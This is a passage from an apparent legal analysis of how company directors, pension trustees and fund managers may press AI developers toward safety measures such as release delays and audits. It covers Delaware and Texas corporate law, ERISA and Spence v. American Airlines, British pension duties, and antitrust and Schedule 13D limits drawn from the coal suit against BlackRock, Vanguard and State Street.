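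Directors also have a duty of oversight, often called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for keeping themselves informed of the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker linked to a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed over the safety of Boeing's aircraft. The directors of an AI developer would therefore be wise to get regular reports on what its models can do and how they have failed.

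Claims that directors breached their duty of oversight are hard to win, because the shareholder has to show bad faith and not just carelessness. They are stronger when the company has broken a law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers, partly because the complaint did not allege that the company had broken any cybersecurity law. New AI safety laws would therefore also strengthen directors' duty of oversight.

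McRitchie tried to extend directors' duty of oversight to the damage Meta does to its shareholders' other investments. That claim failed along with the others, so the duty covers risks to the company but not to the market.

### A three-month delay

Suppose investors ask a developer's board to postpone a model's release by three months for more testing. The delay would cost the company $2 billion in profit and lower the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 1%.

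A delay for testing might cost a developer $2 billion and lower the risk of an accident by five percentage points. If an accident would cost the developer $60 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the delay saves it an expected $3 billion, and the company comes out $1 billion ahead. The business judgment rule clearly protects directors who hear from the safety staff, discuss the figures and vote to wait. It would still protect them if the testing turned out to lower the risk by only three percentage points, so that the delay lost the company an expected $200 million.

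Now suppose that an accident would cost the developer only $10 billion but would cost other listed companies $200 billion. The delay saves the developer an expected $0.5 billion, so its shareholders lose a net $1.5 billion on their investment in it. Other companies gain an expected $10 billion. An investor in the whole market would want the delay, but the board would risk a lawsuit if it recorded that it was sacrificing the company's value to benefit its shareholders' other holdings.

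Kahan and Rock think such a suit would be strong. They imagine the Big Three electing directors at Exxon who openly promise to cut emissions at the company's expense, and conclude that the promise would come close to a confession of disloyalty. Many charters shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not allow a charter to shield disloyalty or bad faith. The investors could also face claims that they had helped the directors breach their duty. Gordon believes that the business judgment rule would protect a board that reduced systemic risk, and that shareholders who disliked the policy should vote the directors out. Laster did not have to settle that disagreement, since Meta's directors had never tried to serve diversified investors. But he did say that if McRitchie had been right about the law, directors who deliberately pursued the wrong objective might have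 acted in bad faith. By the same reasoning, a board might act in bad faith if it deliberately pursued the diversified-investor model where the single-firm model applies.

The board might have its own reasons to wait. If the directors honestly believed that an accident on this scale would also lead to rules costing the developer another $40 billion, the delay would save the company $2.5 billion, enough to justify its cost. Gordon adds that a board could rationally act to prevent a catastrophe that would overwhelm its own company along with the rest. That argument would be weak if a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model anyway.

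Investors' public statements can make the board's position worse. Shareholders may vote for an advisory proposal out of pure self-interest, but Kahan and Rock warn that directors will find it harder to act on the result if shareholders campaign openly for the benefit of their other holdings. In 2021 BlackRock supported a proposal asking Exxon to report on whether its lobbying matched the Paris climate agreement, citing the risk to Exxon's own reputation. Investors who want an AI developer to delay a release would do well to cite a risk to that developer, provided the reason is true.

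The business judgment rule equally protects a board that refuses to wait. A diversified shareholder could not sue to force a delay in either of these examples unless the directors ignored clear warnings or knowingly broke the law.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

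This makes a delay to protect other companies legally much safer. The directors could count the harm to a hospital whose computers the model might help someone attack, regardless of who owned the hospital. They would not have to justify the delay as profitable, although they would still have to give the $1.5 billion loss some weight. OpenAI went further when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

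The duty to balance permits directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be. Under Delaware's statute, informed directors with no conflict of interest meet this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. A board that released the model on time could probably meet that standard too. Directors will also rarely owe damages, because a failure to balance does not by itself count as disloyalty unless they had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise.

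Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if the company's conduct harms them. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion. Listing its shares on a national exchange would lower the threshold to $2 million, which a small pension fund could meet. OpenAI also answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the charitable foundation that controls it.

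### Where shareholders can still sue

Recent changes in state law make it harder to sue directors, whether for moving too fast or too slowly. Even before these changes, a shareholder suing on a company's behalf had to ask the board to act first or show that asking would be futile. A Facebook shareholder's suit failed because it did not meet that requirement, in the case summarised in Justia's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*.

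A Delaware law passed in March 2025 made it easier for companies to protect deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. *2025*, the law firm Potter Anderson's review of the year, reports that shareholders challenged the law as unconstitutional. Under the new rules, an investor who wants to know why a board released a model early will usually see the minutes and the papers the directors received, but not their emails, so the reasons directors record in the minutes matter more than before.

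Companies can also leave Delaware, and Laster said they would if its law became too demanding. Tesla moved to Texas after the Court of Chancery ruled against Elon Musk's pay, according to Morris James, another law firm. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier by holding that the business judgment rule protects a decision to move made on a "clear day", when no lawsuit is pending or threatened. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *2025 Delaware Year-End Review* (2026) lists the case among the year's important rulings.

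In May 2025, Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes and let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders to sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion, and hardly anyone but a founder or one of the largest fund managers owns that much. If the board of such a company delayed a model for the sake of its shareholders' other holdings, the fund managers able to sue would mostly be those whose clients had gained from the delay. But a pension fund that thought the board had ignored a dangerous model would also be unable to sue.

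In Nevada, directors generally owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A 2025 amendment also reduced the duties of controlling shareholders. Nevada's statute expressly lets directors consider the national economy and the interests of society, which sounds close to what McRitchie wanted, but they must do so with a view to the interests of the corporation. Kahan and Rock read similar words in Pennsylvania's law as keeping the single-firm model in place.

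## What pension trustees and fund managers may and must do

The universal owner's argument fits investment law better than company law, because pension trustees and fund managers owe their duty to savers, who usually have money in hundreds of companies, while company directors owe theirs to the shareholders of one company. The argument raises three legal questions: whether a fiduciary (anyone who owes a fiduciary duty) may consider systemic AI risk at all, whether it may accept a loss on one holding to protect the others, and whether it must act.

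In the United States and Britain, a fiduciary may generally consider any risk that threatens returns. Whether a fiduciary may deliberately accept losses is much less settled. Under the leading cases, fiduciaries have no duty to press companies for restraint.

### Loyalty, prudence and the whole portfolio

Pension law in both countries grew out of trust law. A trustee must be loyal, acting only for the beneficiaries, and prudent, taking the care a competent person would take in the same job. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) applies these duties to most private employers' pension plans. As the Department of Labor's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020) explains, ERISA also requires fiduciaries to spread a plan's investments to minimise the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to.

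Courts once judged a trustee's investments one at a time, so a trustee could be liable for a single bad stock in a portfolio that had done well. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that nearly every state has adopted, requires courts to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. Gosling considers this portfolio-level duty well established but says the law on managing systemic risk is less developed.

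The portfolio rule mainly protects trustees who buy risky assets. For example, a trustee can hold shares in a volatile drug company because their swings partly offset those of other holdings. Voting to make a company less profitable is different because the trustee causes the loss on purpose. If the law judges the portfolio as a whole, such a vote should be lawful whenever the other holdings can be expected to gain more than the company's shares lose, but the leading American cases did not involve this kind of vote.

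ERISA's investment rule also limits which of a plan's holdings count in a fiduciary's decision. The rule directs a fiduciary to consider an investment's role in "that portion" of the plan's portfolio for which the fiduciary is responsible (quoted in a proposal on choosing investments, Department of Labor, 2026). A board in charge of all the plan's money can therefore weigh an AI developer against everything else the plan owns, but a manager hired to run only its technology shares has a much weaker claim to do so.

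### What counts as a benefit

ERISA fiduciaries must act for the exclusive purpose of providing "benefits" to members. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), employees of an Ohio bank sued because their retirement plan had kept investing in the bank's own shares while the price collapsed. The bank argued that its fiduciaries deserved some leniency because employee ownership was one of the plan's aims. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that "benefits" means only financial benefits, as Chambers' *Court Finds American Airlines Liable for Breach of Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* notes in its account of a later case.

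A trustee may therefore consider the risk that an AI accident would lower the value of members' investments, but not the risk that it would kill members or that AI would take their jobs. The ruling restricts the kind of harm a trustee can consider, but does not require the harm to occur at the company whose shares the trustee is voting. Gains on the plan's other 499 companies are financial benefits, just like gains on the developer.

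### The American Airlines case

The most important recent case on how pension investors vote is *Spence v. American Airlines*. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline and the committee that ran its 401(k) plans, retirement accounts in which the worker bears the gains and losses. According to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), Spence argued that the defendants had let an investment manager promote an ESG agenda through votes and shareholder activism at the expense of members' returns. The manager was BlackRock, also a large shareholder in the airline.

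In January 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.* (2025) that the defendants had been disloyal but not imprudent. They had let the airline's own interest in ESG goals, and BlackRock's, influence the retirement plan. But they had followed the usual practices of the industry, which defeated the claim of imprudence, though not the claim of disloyalty.

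The plan's members received no money because Spence had not proved that the disloyalty caused a loss. But O'Connor issued a permanent injunction with governance, stewardship and transparency measures intended to keep non-financial aims out of the plan's management and voting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025). In February 2026 the court refused to reconsider the case and awarded about $4.6 million in legal fees, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*. So a plan can lose an expensive lawsuit over its votes even if nobody can show that those votes cost members money.

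*Spence* is a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also doesn't rule out a vote that fiduciaries cast to raise the plan's total return. But they would have to convince a judge that this was their real reason, which would be harder if a manager had praised the same vote as good for society. The reasoning also applies to votes against caution. If a company that builds AI models told its pension committee to oppose safety audits because audits would slow the company's own products, the committee would be disloyal if it obeyed.

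### The Labor Department's changing rule

The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA's fiduciary rules, has treated shareholder votes as plan assets since the 1980s. Its *Technical Release 2026-01* (2026) sets out the history of its guidance. The department has reworded that guidance several times, and some versions suit a universal owner better than others.

| Year | What the department said about votes | Can a fiduciary accept a loss on one holding? |
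|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A plan may try to influence a company if that should raise the value of its investment in that company | The wording points to no |
| 2008 | Fiduciaries must consider only the economic value of the plan's investment, and must not vote if voting would cost more than it gains | Unclear |
| 2020 | Fiduciaries may not put members' financial benefits second to non-financial aims | Possibly, for a financial reason |
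| 2022 | Fiduciaries must rely on factors relevant to risk and return, which may include ESG | Possibly, for a financial reason |
| 2026 (proposed) | Fiduciaries must act with the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' financial interests under the plan | Possibly, for a financial reason |

The 2022 rule is still in force. When the department adopted the rule, it said the 2020 investment rule had had a "chilling effect" on the proper use of ESG factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments*. The 2022 rule dropped the earlier division of factors into "pecuniary" and "non-pecuniary", but it still forbids fiduciaries to give up returns or take extra risk for aims unrelated to members' benefits.

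In November 2026 the department proposed to replace parts of the rule. The National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules* reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The proposal would delete the statement that relevant factors may include ESG, though a fiduciary could still consider such a factor if it affected risk and return. It would also delete the tiebreaker provision, which lets fiduciaries choose between financially equal investments on other grounds, and a provision that lets them consider members' preferences when they put together a menu of sound funds.

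A universal owner needs neither provision, because the argument for caution at AI developers is supposed to be financial. The word "maximizing" matters more to it. The current rule forbids fiduciaries to put members' financial interests second, which might suggest that they may pursue another aim if it costs members nothing. K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) explains that the department wants to rule out that reading. A trustee who votes for AI safety would then have to expect the plan to gain financially, and could no longer defend the vote by saying that it did some good and no financial harm.

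A trustee who does expect a gain could also rely on the same word. In its April 2026 release, the department had already said that fiduciaries must act only to maximise risk-adjusted return. A vote that makes a market crash less likely can raise risk-adjusted return even if the average return stays the same, which is close to Gordon's argument for reducing market-wide risk. But the release does not specify whether it means the return on the whole plan or on the single holding.

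The cost of voting could be the larger obstacle. The proposal would restore a 2020 statement that fiduciaries need not vote every proxy (a ballot cast without attending the shareholder meeting), and it would require them to consider the cost of voting. A board that found AI safety too difficult to assess could then more easily skip votes on it.

*DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the fund industry's trade body welcomed the proposal as neutral. As You Sow, which campaigns through shareholder proposals, objects to it in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). The deletions would directly affect few savers, because only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025. The voting provisions could matter more because they also apply to shares held in ordinary portfolios.

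Congress could make the restriction harder to reverse. In January 2026 the House narrowly passed a bill that would write a similar "pecuniary-only" standard into ERISA itself, but PLANSPONSOR's *DOL’s Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House* describes the Senate version as stalled and unlikely to pass.

### Public funds and the managers of index funds

ERISA does not cover state and local government pension funds, so state law determines what the trustees of many of the largest American funds may do. Several states have passed laws on ESG investing, ESG voting and public pension decisions, as Simpson Thacher's *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG* (2026) notes. Florida's 2023 law, among the strictest, requires those who manage state pension money to rely only on "pecuniary factors", which it defines as factors likely to have a material effect on an investment's risk or returns.

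Florida's definition refers to "an investment", so a critic could argue that a factor counts only if it affects the company whose shares the fund is voting. A fund could answer that systemic AI risk affects every investment it holds. That answer is reasonable, but a public official who would have to defend it to a hostile legislature may prefer to vote with management.

States have also begun to regulate proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote. Some of these laws require an adviser to disclose when a recommendation rests on something other than risk-adjusted return. In its April release, the department says that ERISA generally leaves such laws in place, because an adviser should never give a plan that kind of advice. It also warns advisers that they can become fiduciaries if they control a plan's votes or give it regular, individual advice for a fee, even if their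 contracts say otherwise. An adviser that recommended audits at a developer for the sake of the whole market would need a convincing financial analysis.

Index funds open to the public come under different rules. When a 401(k) plan buys shares in a mutual fund, ERISA treats those shares as plan assets, but not the company shares the fund owns. Securities law therefore governs how Vanguard votes its S&P 500 fund's shares in a developer, and it requires managers to vote in the best interest of their client, the fund. A manager can reasonably argue that an index fund benefits from less market-wide risk. It can't argue this for a fund that holds only technology companies, which is the conflict Tallarita describes.

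### Members' money and members' views in Britain

British courts considered an early version of the universal owner's argument in *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The National Union of Mineworkers had appointed half the trustees of the coal industry's pension scheme, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. These trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless it ruled out new overseas investment and any investment in energy that competed with coal. They argued, among other things, that the scheme's members would gain from a stronger coal industry and a stronger British economy.

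The judge, Robert Megarry, held that trustees of a pension scheme must normally seek the best financial outcome for its members. He also considered the promised gains too speculative, because even such a large scheme could not noticeably change the national economy by restricting its own investments. Universal owners today would reply that investors together have far more influence than one scheme, but each board still has to explain what its own vote would achieve.

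The Law Commission, which advises the British government on reforming the law, restated trustees' duties in 2014. Trustees should take account of anything financially material to the scheme, whether or not people call it ethical or environmental. They may also act on a non-financial concern if it passes both of these tests:

- They have good reason to think that members share the concern.
- Acting on it does not risk significant financial harm to the scheme.

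This gives British trustees an option that American private plans do not have. If a scheme's members fear that AI could kill them and broadly agree that developers should test models more carefully, the trustees could vote for more testing at a small cost to the scheme, without proving that the scheme would profit. The Commission was more cautious about issues that divide members, where it thought courts might expect trustees to concentrate on returns. A request for safety tests would probably divide members less than a request to halt AI training.

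In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court let two charities adopt an investment policy based on the Paris climate agreement, even though it ruled out much of the market and might lower returns. The trustees had reasonably weighed the possible financial cost against the conflict between some investments and the charities' environmental purposes. A pension scheme exists to pay pensions, so its trustees can't rely on the same conflict. The case is more useful to them as an example of a court accepting a careful judgment about effects that nobody could measure exactly.

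Members who want trustees to do more have had little success in court. In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme*, two members tried to sue the directors of the company that runs Britain's largest private pension scheme, arguing partly that it had no adequate plan to stop investing in fossil fuels. In 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim proceed because the members were suing on the company's behalf and had not shown that it had suffered a loss. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a prudent trustee must act against climate change.

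Official and expert guidance has moved toward a broader view of financial risk. Since 2019, British regulations have required most schemes to publish their policies on financially material ESG factors and on engagement with companies. In February 2024 the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of legal experts that studies uncertainties in financial law, published a paper on climate change and trustees' duties. The committee treated climate change as a potential financial risk and warned trustees against ignoring it merely because they couldn't quantify it. In late 2025 the government said it would provide for statutory guidance on how trustees may weigh such wider risks. This guidance can make trustees more confident, but it is unlikely to specify how they should vote.

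### European permission and Norway's mandate

A 2016 European Union directive requires member states to let occupational pension funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors. American law focuses on how AI might damage the portfolio, but under the directive a fund may also consider how its portfolio might damage society. The fund must still invest in the best long-term interests of its members as a whole, so it may not sacrifice their pensions for a public cause.

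Norway's sovereign wealth fund has no individual members who could sue it over a vote. Parliament and the finance ministry set its duties. In its mandate, the ministry instructs the fund to seek the highest possible return at acceptable risk, and states that good long-term returns depend on sustainable development and well-functioning markets. This comes close to an official instruction to act as a universal owner, although a later government could rewrite the mandate.

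Investors' published AI policies reflect some of these legal differences. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares the policies of large investors. San Francisco's public pension fund may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed a company's shareholders. Railpen, which runs British railway workers' pensions, may do so over "egregious social impact" combined with inadequate governance. The manager of Norway's fund expects companies to assess risks to people and society as well as to their own business. Majority Action, which campaigns for stronger stewardship, attributes the difference partly to broader fiduciary rules in Europe and Britain, though European investors may also care more about these issues.

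*A Legal Framework for Impact*, a 2021 report by the law firm Freshfields, compared investors' duties in 11 jurisdictions. UN-backed investor groups and the Generation Foundation, all of which support sustainable investing, commissioned the report. Freshfields distinguished pursuing a social or environmental goal to protect returns from pursuing it for its own sake. It found that the law generally allows the first, and may require investors to consider such a goal where it would help them meet their financial objectives. Investors who must consider a goal may still conclude, after proper thought, that it isn't worth pursuing.

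### A trustee board votes on safety audits

Suppose an American private pension plan holds $10 billion of shares, including $300 million in an AI developer. Another shareholder has proposed that the developer have independent experts audit each major model before release. The plan's trustees ask their staff how the audits would affect the portfolio. The staff assume a 2% chance that a hurried release will cause an accident that lowers the value of the plan's other holdings by 5%, and that audits would prevent half of such accidents.

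| Effect on the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audits lower the developer's value by 0.5% | −$1.5 million |
| Later access to new models lowers the value of other holdings by 0.01% | −$1.0 million |
| Audits remove half of the expected loss from accidents | +$4.9 million |
| Net gain | +$2.4 million |

On these invented figures, the trustees may support the audits even though they expect to lose money on the developer. But the net gain disappears if there is an even chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, because the benefit of the audits then falls to $2.4 million.

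The trustees must also consider what their vote is worth. If it has one chance in a thousand of deciding whether the audits happen, the expected gain is about $2,400. Paying a consultant $20,000 to study the question would waste members' money. If the plan already has suitable research and casting the vote costs $500, voting makes sense. Sharing the research with other funds would also reduce the cost, as far as competition and disclosure rules allow it.

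To defend its vote later, the board should record findings on these points:

- how a hurried release by this developer could damage other companies, and how soon
- what the audits would cost the developer and the companies waiting for its models
- how much danger the audits would remove, given what rivals are likely to do
- what the plan's vote could achieve, and what it would cost to decide and cast it
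- whether the trustees, the employer or their advisers have a stake in the result
- when the board will review its decision

Trustees would be disloyal if they voted for audits to slow the loss of members' jobs, even if every member approved, or against audits because the employer wanted the developer's next model sooner. A trustee who privately worries about human extinction is in a harder position, because ERISA uses the word "solely" and, on a strict reading, even a mixed motive breaches the duty. The financial case therefore has to be strong enough to justify the vote by itself.

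Trustees vote imprudently when they decide carelessly, for instance by copying a campaign group's estimate without checking it or by never asking whether anyone is qualified to carry out the audits. A reasonable decision is not imprudent just because it turns out badly.

The trustees in the example expect the audits to lower the developer's value. If they instead honestly believed that audits would save the developer more in lawsuits and lost customers than the audits cost, they wouldn't need the portfolio argument. That reason would satisfy even the department's 1994 wording, and the developer's directors could act on it too. San Francisco's fund and Vermont's public pension fund both treat AI as a risk to the individual company.

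A British board with the same figures might find the vote easier to justify. The audits cost about $2.5 million in total, only 0.025% of the portfolio, so a board with good evidence that members wanted them could rely on the Law Commission's test even if the financial benefit was doubtful.

### Whether doing nothing could be a breach

Supporters of a duty to act can argue from accepted rules. Votes are plan assets, so fiduciaries must manage them with care. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that ERISA fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments. Diversification doesn't protect a plan against a market-wide disaster. If trustees believe such a disaster is a serious possibility, and that a vote that costs almost nothing would reduce the risk enough to benefit the plan, it is hard to see why a prudent person wouldn't use it. The proposed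 duty to maximise members' financial interests would strengthen this argument. Gosling writes that where a systemic risk threatens a portfolio's returns, acting on it may be "permissible, even required".

One lawsuit over climate risk has come fairly close to establishing such a duty. Mark McVeigh, a young Australian, sued the pension fund REST for failing to manage that risk. In a 2020 settlement, which doesn't bind other funds, REST accepted that climate change was a material financial risk and promised to do more about it.

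American courts usually judge fiduciaries' prudence by how they made a decision, and compare them with others in the same business. In *Spence*, following industry practice was enough to defeat the claim of imprudence. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. A board that ignores AI is therefore doing what most of its peers do.

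Proving a loss would be even harder, because after an AI accident a member would have to show that the plan's vote could have prevented it, although the plan might own less than a thousandth of the developer. If the plan promises a fixed pension, the member may not be able to sue at all. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court held that two retirees could not sue over alleged mismanagement because they had received their full pensions and would keep receiving the same amount whether they won or lost.

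Courts also have good reason to leave trustees some freedom in deciding whether to support slower AI releases. AI companies make up so much of a typical portfolio that trustees could reasonably decide that slower releases would cost members more than they saved. A judge who ordered trustees to support caution would be imposing a forecast about AI as a legal duty.

A claim would have the best chance against trustees who ignored their own conclusions. Suppose a board records that an AI accident is among the biggest threats to the fund and that supporting audits would be worth the cost. If the board then lets its manager vote against audits without asking why, a member could argue that the trustees failed to monitor the manager.

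## Antitrust and disclosure rules on joint pressure

A trustee board that votes for audits at one developer faces little antitrust risk. But in most models of AI races, slowing one developer achieves much less than slowing all of them, and investors who get several competitors to slow down together may violate antitrust law. When rivals agree to sell less, customers pay more or go without. An agreement to release AI models later could hurt customers in the same way, even if everyone involved cared only about safety.

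### The Sherman and Clayton Acts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement can be unspoken, and a court can infer it from circumstantial evidence, but competitors don't break the law merely by behaving alike. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", so defendants cannot argue that it was harmless. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show actual or likely harm to competition in a particular market.

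Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids anyone to acquire shares if the purchase, or the owner's use of the shares by voting "or otherwise", may substantially lessen competition. It doesn't require an agreement, so a manager with large stakes in several developers could break it alone. The section exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition or try to do so. Index funds depend on this exemption because they cannot avoid owning rivals.

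A pension fund that owns 0.3% of each developer is too small to worry much about the Clayton Act or to change a developer's plans by itself. If it seeks allies, it has to consider the Sherman Act.

Good intentions are not a defense under either statute. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Courts also generally refuse to let gains elsewhere in the economy excuse harm to competition in one market. The universal owner's argument relies largely on such gains, so it would do little to help a defendant, even if it persuades a trustee. Part of the argument might help the plaintiff, because an investor that owns shares in competing developers has a reason to want less competition between them.

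### The coal case

In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares to hold down American coal output. Two more states joined later. Together, the three asset managers owned between 25% and 34% of each of seven coal companies and smaller stakes in two others.

According to the states, the managers joined climate groups, publicly endorsed the groups' goals, and then pressed the coal companies to meet them. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. BlackRock and State Street voted against some directors of coal companies, citing poor climate disclosure, while Vanguard met with executives. The states alleged that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by mining less.

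Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5% while the companies' output of it fell 19.2%. A company with those changes in price and output would take in about 1% more revenue while mining less coal. In the southern Powder River Basin, the listed companies cut output by 18.2% while privately held producers raised theirs by 6.1%.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department filed a joint statement of interest supporting the states. According to the FTC's announcement, the agencies argued that managers can be liable under the Clayton Act when they use shares in competing companies for anticompetitive ends. They also said that managers could still confer with boards about good governance.

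On 1 August 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) let nearly all of the case proceed. On the Clayton Act claim, Judge Jeremy Kernodle held that investors can break the law without controlling a company. The Supreme Court had found du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors large enough. Owning shares in competitors is not a violation by itself, but the exemption doesn't protect an investor who uses votes or meetings to reduce competition.

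Kernodle called the Sherman Act claim "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, and he accepted that a manager who joins a climate group makes a public commitment, not necessarily a promise to other managers. But the states alleged that the managers had acted in parallel, shared moral and financial motives, and demanded the same kinds of information, and he found this enough to make an agreement plausible. He declined to apply the per se rule because the alleged agreement was between investors, not between coal companies, and courts had no experience with that kind of restraint.

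He also let the states pursue a separate claim that the emissions disclosures the managers wanted would let each coal company work out how much its rivals planned to produce.

Kernodle had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers conspired or affected coal output. The managers point out that output rose between 2020 and 2022 and that the pandemic explains at least part of the earlier fall. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) also attributes the limits on production to broader economic and logistical forces.

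### Vanguard's settlement and the remaining claims

Vanguard settled in February 2026. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it pays $29.5 million, admits no wrongdoing and accepts limits on its stewardship for five years. The limits cover American shares held by the US funds that Vanguard itself advises. It may not:

- try to direct a company's strategy or operations
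- nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals
- threaten to sell shares to get a company to act
- belong to an organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets

Vanguard must vote and hold meetings solely to seek the best long-term returns for the investors in each fund. The agreement confirms that Vanguard may raise governance topics that protect shareholder value "at the particular company in question". A request to delay a model for the sake of other companies in the portfolio would fall outside that permission and would probably count as an attempt to direct operations.

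The states and Vanguard's peers have reason to describe the deal differently. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026) calls the commitments the strongest in the industry, while Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) says they largely reflect existing practice. Big index managers rarely nominated directors even before the deal. But Vanguard also had to leave PRI, a UN-backed network of responsible investors, and it can't join a future coalition that sets output targets for AI.

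BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit. By April 2026, only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for people who had bought coal indirectly (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026). The two managers replied that several other markets stand between their investments and household electricity prices (MLex, *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims*, 2026). In November the judge narrowed the suit but let the claims for those two states' electricity consumers stand (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026).

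### How much of the coal case fits AI

A plaintiff could use much of Kernodle's reasoning against investors in AI. If the Big Three joined a group committed to slower AI development, made matching statements and voted against directors who refused to slow down, the Clayton Act exemption might not protect them. A shared fear of catastrophe would supply a motive for conspiracy, as a shared concern about the climate did. A demand that developers publish future release dates would resemble the alleged demand for information about future coal output.

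The biggest difference is that a developer can test a model more thoroughly without selling less of it, whereas the states said a coal company could cut emissions only by cutting production. Kernodle distinguished the climate groups from a trade association that let manufacturers put its logo on products meeting certain quality standards. Manufacturers could still sell, and customers could still buy, products without the logo. A voluntary safety certificate for AI models would be more like that logo than like a cut in coal output.

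Investors also have less influence over developers whose founder controls the vote. If unlisted laboratories kept releasing models while the listed developers slowed down, a plaintiff could use them for comparison, like the private coal producers. The defendants could answer that customers had other suppliers.

Harm would be harder to prove than in the coal case, because an unreleased model can't be measured in tons as coal can. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of a decades-long conspiracy to hold back renewable energy and electric cars. A&O Shearman's *Michigan Court Dismisses Energy Antitrust Suit For Lack Of Standing* (2026) explains that too many other forces affected energy prices, and that direct customers and renewable energy developers would have been better placed to sue. A company that buys access to AI models directly from a developer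 would avoid part of that problem, and the federal agencies could sue without having suffered a loss.

The managers' sales material could create another risk. Kernodle let several states pursue claims that BlackRock had misled customers by advertising funds as having no ESG strategy while using the funds' shares to promote one. A manager that sold a plain index fund and used the fund's votes to slow AI could face a similar complaint.

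### When engagement becomes pressure for control

Securities law also restricts joint pressure, through disclosure rules. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares must normally file Schedule 13D, a detailed public statement of its holdings and plans, within five business days. An institution that does not aim to influence control of the company can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G instead. The Big Three use 13G at many companies. A manager that lost the right to use 13G could still press a developer to change, but it would have to disclose its plans and update the filing more often.

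In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these filings, took a stricter view of when engaging with a company makes an investor ineligible for the short form, Schedule 13G. This view appears in guidance that the SEC (2017) last updated in November 2026. An investor may generally tell executives what it thinks about a topic and how its views may inform its votes. It may lose the right to use Schedule 13G if it pressures them to adopt a specific measure. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications Of Shareholder Engagement* gives the example of an investor that makes its support for directors conditional on a change of policy.

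BlackRock could therefore tell Alphabet that it favors independent audits and that it considers a board's oversight of AI when it votes. If BlackRock said it would oppose the directors unless Alphabet commissioned an audit by June, it might have to switch to Schedule 13D.

Investors who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares form a "group", and the law adds up their holdings. Seventeen pension funds with 0.3% each would together hold 5.1% and would have to report it.

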